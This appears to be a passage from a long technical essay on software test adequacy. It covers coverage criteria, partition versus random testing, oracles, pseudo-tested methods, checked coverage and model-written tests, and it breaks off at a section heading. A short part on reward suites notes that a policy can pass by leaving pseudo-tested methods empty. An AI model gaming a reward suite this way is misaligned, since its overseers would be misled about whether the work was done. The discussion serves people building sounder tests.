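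The last axiom, as Memon explains in course slides, rules out criteria such as statement and branch coverage, which don't require tests of how pieces of a program interact. If a suite covers every branch in two consecutive pieces of code, it covers every branch of the whole. But a suite can satisfy all-uses within each piece without satisfying it for the whole. In the delivery function, a large collected order and a small delivered order cover all the pairs within lines 1 to 3 and within lines 4 to 6, but they miss the pair that connects line 3 to line 6.

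However, an absurd criterion can satisfy all of these axioms. Memon describes one called Gödel adequacy, in which every program has a unique number and a suite is sufficient if its inputs include that number, regardless of what the program does or is supposed to do. Weyuker later added three axioms to exclude unsuitable criteria. Renaming variables must not affect which suites are sufficient, for every number *n* some programs must need at least *n* tests, and a sufficient suite must run every reachable statement. Gödel adequacy violates all three. But the axioms still could not distinguish between most of the criteria that researchers had seriously proposed. In 1989 Hamlet, and separately Zweben and Gourlay, questioned whether the axioms could provide a useful comparison.

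Zhu and Hall proposed other axioms for criteria that give a grade from 0 to 1. One is a law of diminishing returns, under which a given set of tests adds less to the grade the more tests the suite already contains. If *C*(*t*) is the grade of suite *t*, and suite *c* is part of suite *d*, then

*C*(*t* ∪ *c*) − *C*(*c*) ≥ *C*(*t* ∪ *d*) − *C*(*d*).

Statement coverage satisfies this law, because any statement that *t* adds to the larger suite would also be new to the smaller one. MC/DC does not satisfy it if the grade is the share of conditions that the suite isolates. In the membership example, test FTF isolates no condition by itself, but it isolates membership if the suite already contains TTF. One could see this as a flaw in the law rather than in MC/DC.

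### Obstacles to practical use

Data-flow coverage was not among the measures that Groce and colleagues found in significant use in 2014. The number of tests it requires does not seem to be the main obstacle to its use. According to Zhu and colleagues, Weyuker measured how many tests were enough to satisfy each data-flow criterion on more than 100 Pascal subroutines. For every criterion, the number grew roughly linearly with the number of decisions, by less than one test per extra decision.

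Infeasible paths are a bigger problem. In Weyuker's experiments, on average 49% of the paths that all-du-paths required were infeasible in one group of programs and 56% in another. When a tool reports an unexercised path, the programmer has to work out whether a test is missing or no test can exercise it. Weyuker warned that the number of tests therefore understates the effort.

Arrays and pointers make it hard even to list the pairs. If a program writes to `prices[i]` and later reads `prices[j]`, the two form a pair only if *i* and *j* are equal, which no algorithm can determine in general. A tool can treat the whole array as one variable, as ASSET does, but it will then list some pairs that do not exist and miss some that do. Zhu and colleagues cite work from 1993 that found that such mistakes were frequent even in small programs. Pointers cause a similar problem because two of them may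 refer to the same memory. ASSET ignores values that a program accesses through pointers.

Data also flows between functions. Ammann and Offutt, in *Introduction to Software Testing*, note that values change names when one function passes them to another, which makes it very difficult to find the uses that a definition can reach. They think applying data-flow criteria to all such pairs of definitions and uses takes too much work. A tool that examines each function separately avoids this work, but it cannot check whether a value computed in one function is used correctly in another.

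## Choosing inputs by class versus choosing them at random

Subsumption does not show which of two criteria is more likely to expose a fault, so researchers have also compared testing methods using probability. Each goal of a coverage criterion defines a class of inputs, such as all the inputs that make the program run `fee = 0`. A suite reaches full coverage if it includes at least one input from each class. (MC/DC doesn't quite fit this, because its goals concern pairs of tests.) The alternative is to ignore the classes and draw the same number of inputs at random. If random inputs find failures just as often, there is no benefit in dividing the inputs into classes.

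Researchers call these two methods *partition testing* and *random testing*. Most of their results assume that no input belongs to two classes. Path coverage meets this condition because each input follows one path. The classes of statement coverage overlap, since every input runs the first statement. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, point out that overlapping classes can still be split into separate ones. For statement coverage, this produces classes much like those of path coverage.

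### The chance of finding a failure

A program's *failure rate*, θ, is the share of its possible inputs on which it fails. If a tester draws *n* inputs independently, with every input equally likely each time, each draw misses the failures with probability 1 − θ. The chance that at least one test fails is therefore

1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ.

If the tester instead draws *n*ᵢ inputs from class *i*, where the failure rate is θᵢ, the chance is

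1 − ∏(1 − θᵢ)^(*n*ᵢ),

where ∏ means multiplying together the terms for all the classes. Both formulas assume an oracle that rejects every wrong result.

Suppose order totals are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and the shop charges 5 for delivery but nothing on orders of 990 or more. Here are two faulty versions of the function:

```python
def fee_a(total):
    fee = 5
    if total >= 990:
        fee = 2            # should be 0
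    return fee

def fee_b(total):
    if total == 0:
        log("empty order")
    return 5               # free delivery is missing
```

Both versions fail on the same 10 of the 1,000 inputs, so the chance that two random tests find a failure is 1 − 0.99², or about 2.0%. Branch coverage also takes two tests, one for each outcome of the `if`. In `fee_a`, the class for the true outcome contains exactly the ten failing inputs, so one test per class is certain to find a failure. In `fee_b`, one class contains only the harmless input 0, and the other contains the remaining 999. Only the test from the larger class can fail, so the chance of finding a failure is 10/999, or about 1.0%. That is about half the chance with random testing.

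In `fee_a`, only the failing inputs run the faulty statement. In `fee_b`, the programmer forgot a rule, so no branch separates the orders it should apply to from the rest. Branch coverage doesn't help with the first delivery function either, because the one failing input shares a branch with every smaller order. Hamlet and Taylor call missing logic the most common programming mistake and consider specification-based classes particularly good at detecting it. A tester who read the shop's rules and tried one order below 990 and one of 990 or more would have caught both faults.

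### Simulations with many classes

*Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) traces the debate to two books from the late 1970s. Myers called random testing "probably the poorest" way to design tests, while Thayer, Lipow and Nelson recommended it for a program's final testing. In 1984 Duran and Ntafos compared the two methods by simulating programs with 25 or 50 classes of varying size and drawing one test from each class. Each class had a 2% chance of having a failure rate above 98%, and otherwise its failure rate was below 4.9%.

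Partition testing did only slightly better than the same number of random tests, even though these assumptions seem to favor it by making one test almost sure to expose a bad class. With 25 classes, 32 random tests were enough to match partition testing.

Hamlet and Taylor found this counterintuitive and repeated the simulation with other settings. For the original case with 25 classes, they estimated the chance of finding a failure at 75% for partition testing and 66% for random testing. They then varied how common and how uniform the bad classes were. Random testing was always at least 80% as likely as partition testing to find a failure.

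The gap is usually small, and it becomes large only when the classes are about as small as the group of failing inputs. If the order totals are divided into ten classes of 100, with all ten failing inputs in the last class, one test per class has a 10% chance of finding a failure, and ten random tests have a 9.6% chance. If they are divided into 100 classes of ten, with the failing inputs filling one class, one test per class is certain to find a failure, while 100 random tests have a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Hamlet and Taylor identify this as roughly the limit for classes of equal size with one test each, where random testing is always at least 63% as likely to find a failure as testing by class.

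Hamlet and Taylor also saw problems with the original model. The simulated programs failed on about 4% of their inputs, far more than a released program should, and the failure-prone classes were no smaller than the others. When they made these classes smaller, so that random inputs reached them less often, random testing's chance of finding a failure fell to as little as 77% of partition testing's. Whether every input in a failure-prone class failed mattered less. In another simulation, they let the failure rates of these classes range from 20% to 100% instead of 90% to 100%, which reduced partition testing's chance by at most 22%.

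Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing has an advantage only if it puts extra tests where failures are likely. Coverage criteria may not do this, because they group inputs by the code they run, whether or not anyone expects that code to fail. As an improvement, Hamlet and Taylor proposed "suspicion testing", which means testing suspect routines more heavily, such as those that the least experienced programmer wrote, that have failed before or that changed late in the project.

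They also warned against treating a passing suite as evidence of reliability. To be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about 4.6 million passing tests, drawn at random from the inputs users typically supply. One passing test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25.

### Allocating tests in proportion to class size

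Weyuker and Jeng studied the formulas directly in *Analyzing partition testing strategies* (1991). They found that partition testing can be better or worse than random testing, depending on how the failing inputs are distributed among the classes, which testers rarely know. But if all classes have the same size and receive the same number of tests, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, whatever that distribution is.

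Choosing inputs by class can improve the chance of finding a failure only slightly. If a tester splits the order totals into 0–499 and 500–999 and draws one test from each half, the chance is 2.00%, compared with 1.99% for two random tests. If five of the failing inputs were in each half, the chances would be equal.

Chen and Yu extended the result to classes of different sizes, showing that partition testing is never worse than random testing if each class gets tests in proportion to its size. A test from class *i* has probability 1 − θᵢ of missing, and under proportional allocation these probabilities average exactly 1 − θ over the *n* tests. The chance that every test misses is the product of the *n* probabilities. Since the product of numbers with a given average is largest when they are all equal, this chance is at most (1 − θ)ⁿ, the chance that *n* random tests all miss.

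For example, a tester might have five tests to divide between a class of 200 inputs and a class of 800. Proportional allocation puts one test in the small class and four in the large one. The table compares this allocation with its reverse and with random testing, for two possible locations of the ten failing inputs.

| Five tests | Failing inputs all in the small class | Failing inputs all in the large class |
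|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| One small, four large | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| Four small, one large | 18.5% | 1.3% |

The reverse allocation helps only if the tester has guessed correctly where the failures are. Chen and Yu later proved that proportional allocation is the only kind that is never worse than random testing, whatever the program, because all the failing inputs might be in a class that receives less than its share of tests.

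Coverage criteria don't satisfy this condition in general, because they require at least one test from each class regardless of its size. In `fee_b`, a proportional suite that tests the input 0 once would need 999 tests from the other class. Ntafos objected in 1998 that proportional allocation can require too many tests and that it makes partition testing resemble a weaker method.

Chen, Tse and Yu replied that testers can approximate proportional allocation by drawing one test from each class and then repeatedly adding a test to the class with the fewest tests relative to its size. In simulations of several such approximations, about 99% of the allocations did better on average than random testing. Chen, Tse and Yu also said that they had never called the strategy optimal. They recommend it as a safe choice for testers who know nothing about where the failures are. Any suite with a test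 in every class also has a chance of finding a failure at least as high as the failure rate of the worst class, which random testing does not guarantee.

The measured benefit is modest. Chan and colleagues tried one version of the strategy, which runs one test from each of *n* equal classes, on published programs with planted errors. According to Chen, Tse and Yu, this version improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average and by 27% at most. *PSALM* (2025) extends the theory by proving a similar guarantee for metamorphic testing, which checks relations between the results of several runs when the correct result of each is hard to determine.

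### When failure rates are uncertain

The formulas treat each class's failure rate as a fixed number. Testers don't know these rates, so Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, modeled them as random variables. Gutjahr found that assuming known failure rates systematically favors random testing. If the failure rates of *k* classes are independent and have the same expected value, partition testing can be up to *k* times as likely as random testing to find a failure.

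The classes of `fee_b` show how this can happen. Suppose the input 0 and the other 999 inputs each have their own code, and each piece of code has a 1% chance of being entirely wrong. One test per class then has a 1 − 0.99², or about 2.0%, chance of finding a failure. Two random tests will almost always both come from the large class, so their chance is only about 1.0%. Choosing by class nearly doubles the chance of finding a failure here, although the same two classes halved it earlier.

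The results differ because the earlier calculation put every failure in the large class, whereas Gutjahr's model assumes the program is as likely to mishandle a small class as a large one. This assumption is plausible if each class has its own code, since a programmer can mistype a rarely used line as easily as a common one. It is less plausible for a forgotten rule, which has no code of its own. Chen, Tse and Yu read Gutjahr's work as support for partition testing, particularly when the classes differ greatly in size and the program treats inputs within each class similarly.

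The theory therefore predicts that coverage will help when its classes group failing inputs together. The benefit should be largest for faults in code that few inputs reach, because random tests would probably miss that code. Coverage should help little with a fault that affects only a few of the many inputs in a class.

### The "properly covers" relation

*A formal analysis of the fault-detecting ability of testing methods* (Frankl and Weyuker, 1993) compares criteria with each other, using a similar model that allows classes to overlap. In this model, the tester draws one random input for each goal, even if an earlier test has already met that goal.

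Branch coverage subsumes statement coverage but can be less likely to find a failure. Suppose a function contains only `if total < 500` and one statement that runs when the condition is true, and it fails on ten of its 1,000 possible inputs, all below 500. Statement coverage requires a test for each of the two statements, chosen here at random from the inputs that run it. Every input runs the `if`, so the first test has a 1% chance of failing. Only the 500 inputs below 500 run the other statement, so the second test has a 2% chance. The chance that at least one test fails is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 3.0%. Branch coverage requires one random test below 500 and one at 500 or above. Only the test below 500 can fail, so the chance is 2.0%.

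Criterion A *properly covers* criterion B for a program if every class of B is a union of classes of A, and these unions together use no class of A more often than A lists it. Branch coverage does not properly cover statement coverage in this example. Statement coverage has the class of all inputs, which uses both branch classes, and the class of inputs below 500, which uses one of them again even though branch coverage lists it only once.

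Multiple-condition coverage of the decision *a* and (*b* or *c*) does properly cover branch coverage. Three of the eight combinations make the decision true and the other five make it false, so the two branches together use each combination once.

If A properly covers B, one random test per class of A is at least as likely to find a failure as one random test per class of B, wherever the failing inputs are. This is easiest to see when the classes of A don't overlap. If several of them make up a class of B, at least one must have a failure rate at least as high as that of the whole class, and A requires a test from each. Chen, Tse and Yu credit this line of work with helping to establish that some data-flow criteria are better than branch coverage.

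However, the guarantee holds even when A uses more tests than B, as in the example with eight combinations and two branches. Branch coverage of `fee_b` also properly covers the trivial criterion "run the function once", and its 1.001% chance of finding a failure is no lower than the 1% chance of a single random test. But branch coverage uses two tests, and two random tests would have a 2.0% chance.

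### The cost of choosing inputs

A systematic tool, which analyzes a program to choose each input, may produce fewer tests in the same time than one that picks inputs at random. Böhme and Paul, in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* (2014), calculated how much extra time per test is worthwhile. They assumed ideal conditions for the systematic tool, in which it never tests a class of inputs twice and either every input in a class reveals an error or none does. A random test takes one unit of time and a systematic test takes *c* units.

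In one of their examples, there are 100 classes of equal size and *c* is 2. After 80 units of time, the systematic tool has tested 40 classes, while random testing has drawn 80 inputs and reached about 55 classes on average. Random testing then repeats classes more often, so the systematic tool catches up. Both have reached about 80 classes after 160 units, and the systematic tool finishes all 100 after 200.

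Böhme and Paul then derived a limit for classes of any size. Suppose the goal is to test classes that together contain a share *x* of all inputs, where *x* is at least 63%. The systematic tool can be faster on average only if *c* is below about

1 / (*e* · *x* · (1 − *x*)),

where *e* is about 2.718. For *x* = 90%, the limit is about 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic tool that takes more than 41 milliseconds per test will be slower on average, even under these ideal conditions. With classes of equal size, the limit is only about 26 milliseconds. The systematic tool can afford more time if the goal is more demanding. For *x* = 99%, the general limit on *c* is just over 37.

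Real coverage tools are less efficient than the ideal one because they test some of these classes repeatedly and miss others. They also tend to slow down, since the last uncovered parts of a program are the hardest to reach. *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) therefore proposes starting with random tests and switching to the systematic tool when random testing is expected to need more than *c* units to reach a new class. With equal classes and *c* = 2, the switch comes after random testing has reached half the classes.

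In this model, the effort of running a test includes checking its result. If a person needs five minutes to work out each expected output, spending one extra second to choose the input raises *c* only to about 1.003, so careful selection adds very little effort. The argument for using many random tests is strongest when a machine can check the results. Hamlet and Taylor mention that an old system can sometimes supply the expected outputs for its replacement. A reference solution can do the same for a reward suite.

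## Why a test can run faulty code and still pass

The comparison of random and partition testing assumed an oracle that rejects every wrong result. Many oracles fall short of this, and a test can also run faulty code without producing a wrong result at all. To detect a fault, a test has to get through four steps:

1. The test reaches the fault, which means that it runs the faulty code.
2. The program's state becomes wrong. For example, a variable gets the wrong value.
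3. The wrong state spreads to an output.
4. The oracle checks that output and rejects it.

A test that completes the first three steps triggers the fault, and a test that completes all four detects it. Coverage measures only the first step. Data-flow coverage goes slightly further by requiring the program to use the values it computes, but it does not require a test in which those values are wrong.

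### One fault and five tests

Suppose the shop introduces a coupon that takes 10% off an order, and delivery is free if the discounted total is at least 50. The programmer subtracts 10 instead of 10%:

```python
def delivery_fee(total, coupon):
    if coupon:
        total = total - 10     # should be total * 0.9
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

Each of the first four tests below stops at a different step.

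| Test | Correct program | Faulty program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, no coupon | fee 0 | fee 0 | never reaches the fault |
| 100, coupon | total 90, fee 0 | total 90, fee 0 | the state stays correct |
| 80, coupon | total 72, fee 0 | total 70, fee 0 | the wrong total does not change the fee |
| 58, coupon, checks that the fee is 0 or 5 | total 52.2, fee 0 | total 48, fee 5 | the oracle accepts the wrong fee |
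| 58, coupon, expects a fee of 0 | total 52.2, fee 0 | total 48, fee 5 | detects the fault |

If order totals are whole numbers, the function computes the wrong total for every coupon order except an order of 100, but it charges the wrong fee only for coupon orders of 56 to 59. A suite with orders of 20 and 80 without a coupon, and 20 and 100 with one, follows all four paths through the function. It therefore has full statement, branch, MC/DC, all-uses and path coverage, and every test passes.

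In *Covered Is Not Checked*, Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026) measured how far the tests of eleven open-source Java projects get toward detecting a fault. Their tool, Veritas, makes one mutant for each branch outcome by forcing a decision to go the same way every time, then reruns the tests that reach the decision. Tests reached 12,822 of these mutants without detecting them. For 53% of those, every test already took the forced outcome, so the mutation changed nothing. For nearly all the rest, at least one test took a different path and still passed.

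Reversing a branch outcome that the tests covered caused no test to fail in 18% of cases. A third of the methods with every outcome covered still had at least one outcome that could be reversed undetected. Rahman and colleagues examined 22 of these undetected reversals. In 11, the program gave the same result either way on the inputs the tests used, so detecting the change would take a new input. Only two produced a visible difference that the tests did not check. Eight did not affect the relevant result, such as skipping a shortcut in a comparison, and one was an artifact of the measurement. The sample is small, but it suggests that stronger assertions alone would fix few of these gaps.

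### Pseudo-tested methods

A simpler way to find poorly tested code is to delete it and see whether any test fails. Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016), in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?*, did this one method at a time. They removed each method's body and reran the tests that cover it. If the method had to return a value, they tried two versions that returned different fixed values, such as true and false or 0 and 1. They called a method *pseudo-tested* if no test failed on any version.

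One example is a class that stores a number, with one method that adds to it and another that reports whether it is even. The only test starts at 0, adds 6 and checks that the result is even. This covers every statement and branch, but the test still passes if the adding method is empty, because 0 is also even. The stored number is then wrong, but the error does not affect the one output the test checks.

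Niedermayr and colleagues applied the method to 14 open-source Java projects. In the six projects where they examined unit tests, which each exercise a small piece of code, an average of 11% of the covered methods were pseudo-tested. In the eight where they examined system tests, which run the whole program, the average was 35%, with rates from 6% to 71%. A system test runs many methods and often compares only an end result, such as a report, so the effects of an error have more chances to disappear before the comparison. However, the two kinds of test came from different projects, so differences between the projects may explain some of the gap. Several of the system test suites were also very small, including one with only six tests.

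Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016) concluded that method coverage is a valid indicator of effectiveness for unit tests but not for system tests. Their conclusion about unit tests relies on a low standard, because a covered method counts as pseudo-tested only if no test fails when its whole body is removed. A test that fails when the body is removed could still miss most smaller mistakes in the method. For this reason, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, call the remaining covered methods "required" instead of "tested".

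Vera-Pérez and colleagues repeated the experiment on 21 Java projects, without separating unit and system tests. They found that 2,540 of 28,808 methods (9%) were pseudo-tested, with rates from 1% to 46% in individual projects. Projects whose tests covered a smaller share of methods tended to have higher rates. In the project with the highest rate, which reads and writes scientific image formats, most of the pseudo-tested methods insert metadata into medical images, and the tests never check that metadata.

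They also planted ordinary mutants in the code. The mutation score was on average 52 percentage points lower in pseudo-tested methods than in required ones. Tests still caught some mutants in pseudo-tested methods, because a mutant can crash the program even when emptying the whole method makes no test fail. In one project, a method throws an exception if it receives too few arguments, and every test supplies enough. Emptying the method therefore doesn't affect the tests, but a mutant that always throws the exception makes them fail.

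Vera-Pérez and colleagues traced eight cases to specific problems in the tests. Three had weak oracles, two had no oracle, two had an assertion in the wrong place and one lacked an input. One of the weak oracles was in a test for a class that copies data to two output streams. The test checked that the two streams matched, so it still passed when the program wrote nothing to either. In another case, a test called a comparison method on a list of name pairs but didn't check the results. When the researchers added the missing assertion, they found that the first pair in the test was wrong.

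Developers of three projects reviewed 101 pseudo-tested methods with the researchers and considered only 30 worth the effort of writing better tests.

### Measuring only the code that tests check

Removing a method's body shows only whether the tests fail when all of it is gone. In *Assessing Oracle Quality with Checked Coverage*, Schuler and Zeller (2011) proposed *checked coverage*, which works on single statements. It is the share of statements that run and influence a value that an assertion checks.

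To calculate it, a tool records a run of the test suite and works backward from each assertion. It first finds the statements that computed the checked value, then the statements that computed their inputs, and so on. It also includes the decisions that determined whether those statements ran. Together, these statements and decisions are called a *dynamic slice*. If the delivery function also counted how often customers called it, a test that checked only the fee would run the counting statement, but the slice would not include it.

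Across seven Java projects, average statement coverage was 67% and average checked coverage was 43%. The tool's limitations account for part of the difference. For example, it could not follow values through code written in other languages, and it did not count tests that check only that the program throws an exception.

One test of a parser covered 83% of the parser's statements but had no assertions, so its checked coverage was 0%. Adding an assertion that the result was not null raised checked coverage to 65%, because many statements influence whether the parser returns anything. The measure is useful for revealing missing assertions, but its main weakness is that a weak assertion can raise it this much even though a parser that returned nonsense would still pass the test.

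The coupon example has the same problem. The test with a total of 80 and a coupon checks that the fee is 0, and the faulty line counts as checked because it helps determine that fee. The test still passes because 70 and 72 both qualify for free delivery. Checked coverage requires more than running the code, but it does not show that a wrong value would change the output or that the oracle would reject the changed output.

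Later researchers extended checked coverage to branches and called the difference between ordinary and checked coverage the *coverage gap*. Rahman and colleagues used experiments instead of slices, counting a branch outcome as checked only if forcing the opposite outcome made a test fail. In the eleven projects they studied, the tests covered 64% of branch outcomes and checked 51%.

They then compared the two methods on 8,419 outcomes. Of the 2,531 that slicing counted as checked, 19% could be reversed without making any test fail. Slicing also missed 4,763 outcomes whose reversal made a test fail. Some of these failures were crashes, and in others the original outcome skipped an action, so there was no computed value for a slice to follow. Most came from a single project, where many decisions ran inside the assertion calls.

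The gap appears to reflect real weaknesses in the tests. When Rahman and colleagues weakened the assertions, the gap grew in every project and the tests detected fewer faults of other kinds. The share of these faults that went undetected was also 12 to 55 percentage points higher in code controlled by an unchecked outcome than in code controlled by a checked one.

### Assertions and suite size

If unchecked results are a problem, suites with more assertions should detect more faults. Zhang and Mesbah tested this in *Assertions Are Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2015), using mutants as the faults and 6,700 suites built from the tests of five Java projects. In randomly drawn suites, the number of assertions correlated very strongly with the mutation score. But the number of tests correlated just as strongly, because larger suites also contain more assertions. The results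 from these suites therefore did not establish whether the assertions mattered or only the number of tests.

Zhang and Mesbah tried to separate the effect of the number of assertions from that of the number of tests. In another set of suites, they kept every test and deleted randomly chosen assertions. The number of assertions still had a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.97 with the mutation score, where 1 would mean that the suite with more assertions always scored higher.

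This answers the objection about suite size, but two problems remain. First, adding an assertion to a fixed set of tests can hardly reduce what they detect, so a high correlation is almost inevitable in this design, and it doesn't show how much detection each assertion adds. Second, deleting an assertion can also delete a call to the program, so execution isn't held completely fixed. Schuler and Zeller saw statement coverage fall in most of their projects when they removed assertions.

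In another comparison, Zhang and Mesbah deleted no assertions. They sorted the tests into three groups by number of assertions and built suites from each group. Among suites with the same number of tests, those with more assertions per test detected more mutants. However, tests with many assertions may also be longer and run more code.

When Zhang and Mesbah removed all the assertions from test suites, the suites no longer detected between 28% and 73% of the mutants they had detected before, depending on the project. They still detected the rest because those mutants crashed the program. Similarly, in Schuler and Zeller's seven projects, suites without assertions still detected 54% of the mutants that the original suites detected. A crash can reveal a fault without an assertion, but only if the fault stops the program.

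Running more code is often enough to expose a crash, but a test also needs a check to detect a silent wrong result. This may explain why coverage keeps some predictive value even when the oracles are weak. Among suites with about the same checked coverage, Zhang and Mesbah found rank correlations of 0.50 to 0.76 between statement coverage and the full mutation score. When they counted only the mutants that assertions detected, the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.63.

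### Hard faults in programs written by models

Hamidi and colleagues measured triggering and detection separately in programs written by language models. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 233,300 programs for tasks from four Python benchmarks. Half the programs came from task descriptions that earlier researchers had deliberately made ambiguous or incomplete. A model then wrote extra tests to look for differences between each program and the benchmark's reference solution. These comparisons identified 73,785 faulty programs.

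Most of the faults were easy to expose. About 16% of the faulty programs gave a wrong result on more than 99% of their tests. Hamidi and colleagues discarded the 59% of faulty programs that gave a wrong result on more than a quarter of their tests. For each task and model, they then kept only the program whose fault the fewest tests triggered, which left 6,066 hard-to-expose faults.

For each of these programs, a model wrote a pool of tests, including the assertions. The researchers then simulated a tester who picks tests from the pool at random and keeps each one that raises a chosen measure, either statement coverage, branch coverage or the mutation score. The tester stops when the suite scores as high as the whole pool on that measure. They repeated this 100 times for each fault and measure.

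The table shows the average results. The equal averages give the same weight to each of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The weighted averages account for the number of faults in each combination, which ranges from 14 to 912.

| Suites match the pool on | Triggered (equal) | Detected (equal) | Triggered (weighted) | Detected (weighted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% | 1.4% | 37.3% | 1.0% |
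| Branch coverage | 39.0% | 2.0% | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| Mutation score | 32.3% | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.6% |

The detailed results only partly support the abstract's claim that mutation testing is marginally better than coverage at both triggering and detecting faults. Branch coverage triggered more faults, whether or not the average was weighted by the number of faults in each combination. Mutation testing detected the most faults only in the weighted average, where it led by half a percentage point. The best measure also varied by benchmark, and most of the differences were small. All three measures did little better than random selection when judged by the number of tests a person would have to examine.

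The gap between triggering and detection is much larger than any difference between the measures. At least a third of the hard faults produced a wrong result during testing, but the assertions almost never rejected it. Part of the reason may be that the models wrote their assertions after seeing the faulty program. Earlier research cited by Hamidi and colleagues found that models shown faulty code tend to treat what it does as what it should do. When Hamidi and colleagues hid the code and asked for new assertions based on the task description, using inputs already known to trigger the fault, average detection rose from 1.8% to 8.5% for the suites chosen by mutation score. The best case was GPT-5-mini's faults on BigCodeBench, where detection rose from 1.0% to 28.6%. The average was still far below the 32.3% of faults that these suites triggered, so seeing the faulty code probably explains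 only part of the gap.

The reported detection rates did not change for the suites chosen by statement or branch coverage. Hamidi and colleagues attribute this to the inputs staying the same. That would explain why the tests triggered the same faults, but detecting a triggered fault depends on the assertions, which did change. The lack of improvement in these two groups is therefore hard to interpret.

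The detection rates of 1% to 2% come from faults chosen because few tests triggered them, and from assertions written by models that had seen the wrong code, so they do not describe model-written code or tests in general. Models do much better when the code they see is correct. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2026), ten model configurations wrote tests for existing Python classes, and the suites that ran successfully detected 90% to 96% of the mutants on average. The two results are compatible because an assertion that matches the code's current behavior will fail on many mutants if that behavior is correct, but will pass on the faulty code if it is wrong.

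### Two kinds of oracle in reward suites

A reward suite that compares outputs with those of a reference solution avoids most of this problem. The expected result does not depend on the policy's program, so the suite rejects any wrong output on a tested input, provided that the reference is correct and the comparison is exact. By the equal averages, the same inputs with such an oracle would have detected 32% to 39% of the faults that Hamidi and colleagues selected, instead of 1% to 2%. The remaining 61% to 68% would still have gone undetected, because no chosen input made the program give a wrong result. Better assertions can't catch those faults, so the builder has to add inputs, such as a coupon order of 58.

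A test that compares outputs can still miss a fault if it ignores part of the result. For example, it may check only the returned value when the program should also update a file. It can also miss a fault if the expected output was saved from the faulty program itself. In *snapshot testing*, a common practice for web interfaces, the tool saves the program's own output and later reports any change. Fujita, Tomizawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* that this does not check whether the saved output was correct.

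Tasks that involve changing an existing codebase may have no single output to compare, so their tests often use hand-written assertions. These may check only that a list is not empty or that two streams match, so a wrong program can pass even if a test triggers its fault. The test builder has to look for missing checks as well as missing inputs, and coverage of the reference solution does not reveal missing checks.

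If the builder can empty a method in the reference solution and the suite still passes, the method is pseudo-tested, and a policy that leaves it empty can earn the full reward. When the task requires what the method does, the program with the empty method is a false pass. Sometimes the task does not require it, as with many of the methods that developers told Vera-Pérez and colleagues were not worth testing, so someone has to read the task before adding a check.

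## The correlation between coverage and effectiveness at a fixed suite size

A test has to run faulty code before it can detect the fault, so suites with higher coverage should tend to detect more faults. Researchers have checked this many times by building suites with different coverage and counting the faults each one detects. The results are hard to interpret because coverage and the number of faults detected would both tend to rise as a suite grows, even if coverage had no effect of its own. As Chen and colleagues point out, adding a test can never lower either one.

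Coverage and effectiveness both tend to grow with the number of tests, so they could correlate even if coverage were only a sign of size. The amount of text a suite prints would correlate with effectiveness for the same reason, but nobody would judge a suite by it. If coverage reflected only size, developers could count their tests instead, which is easier. To test this, researchers compare suites with the same number of tests and see whether those with higher coverage still detect more faults.

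### Studies before 2014

Inozemtseva and Holmes reviewed twelve earlier studies. Eight found that at least one type of coverage was related to effectiveness independently of size, but they disagreed about which types and how strongly. Frankl and Weiss found such a relationship for all-uses coverage but not for branch coverage. In 1999 Briand and Pfahl found none for any of the four types they examined. In some studies effectiveness hardly improved until coverage was very high, but in *Using Mutation Analysis for Assessing and Comparing Testing Coverage Criteria*, Andrews, Briand and colleagues found that it rose steadily.

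The correlation also depended on the kind of test. In 2005 Cai and Lyu compared the coverage of basic blocks, which are runs of statements with no branch inside, with the number of mutants detected. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014) report in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers* that coverage accounted for 94% of the variation in mutants detected among tests of exceptional conditions, but less than 5% among tests of normal operation.

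In 2009 Namin and Andrews asked whether coverage improves a suite or only forces testers to write more tests. They measured block, branch and two kinds of data-flow coverage on C and C++ programs of up to 5,680 lines. Coverage was sometimes correlated with effectiveness at a fixed suite size. Size and coverage together predicted effectiveness better than size alone, though the relationship was not linear. They also noted that large suites with low coverage and small suites with high coverage were unattainable in practice, which makes the effects of size and coverage hard to separate.

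Nearly all the programs in these studies were small, but a 2013 study by Gligoric and colleagues included four large ones. For those four, suite size alone correlated with the mutation score at 0.59 to 0.96, so much of the apparent value of coverage could have come from size.

### Kendall's tau

Inozemtseva and Holmes measured the relationship with *Kendall's tau*, written τ, which compares suites two at a time. A pair is *concordant* if the suite with higher coverage also has the higher mutation score, and *discordant* if it has the lower one. If there are no ties,

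τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs.

The result is 1 if coverage puts every pair in the right order, −1 if it puts every pair in the wrong order, and 0 if it is right half the time. Only the order matters, so τ does not assume that the relationship is a straight line. Here are four invented suites for one program:

| Suite | Tests | Coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
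| P | 10 | 30% | 22% |
| Q | 10 | 34% | 20% |
| R | 100 | 61% | 45% |
| S | 100 | 65% | 48% |

Of the six pairs, only P and Q are discordant, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. But four of the five concordant pairs compare a small suite with a large one. Among suites of the same size, τ is −1 for P and Q and 1 for R and S, so the average is 0 and the whole correlation of 0.67 comes from size.

The share of suite pairs that coverage orders correctly is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.30 means that it orders about 65% of pairs correctly and about 35% incorrectly. Groce and colleagues consider this a fairly strong result, since the suite with higher coverage is about twice as likely to be better as it is to be worse.

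### Random subsets of developers' tests

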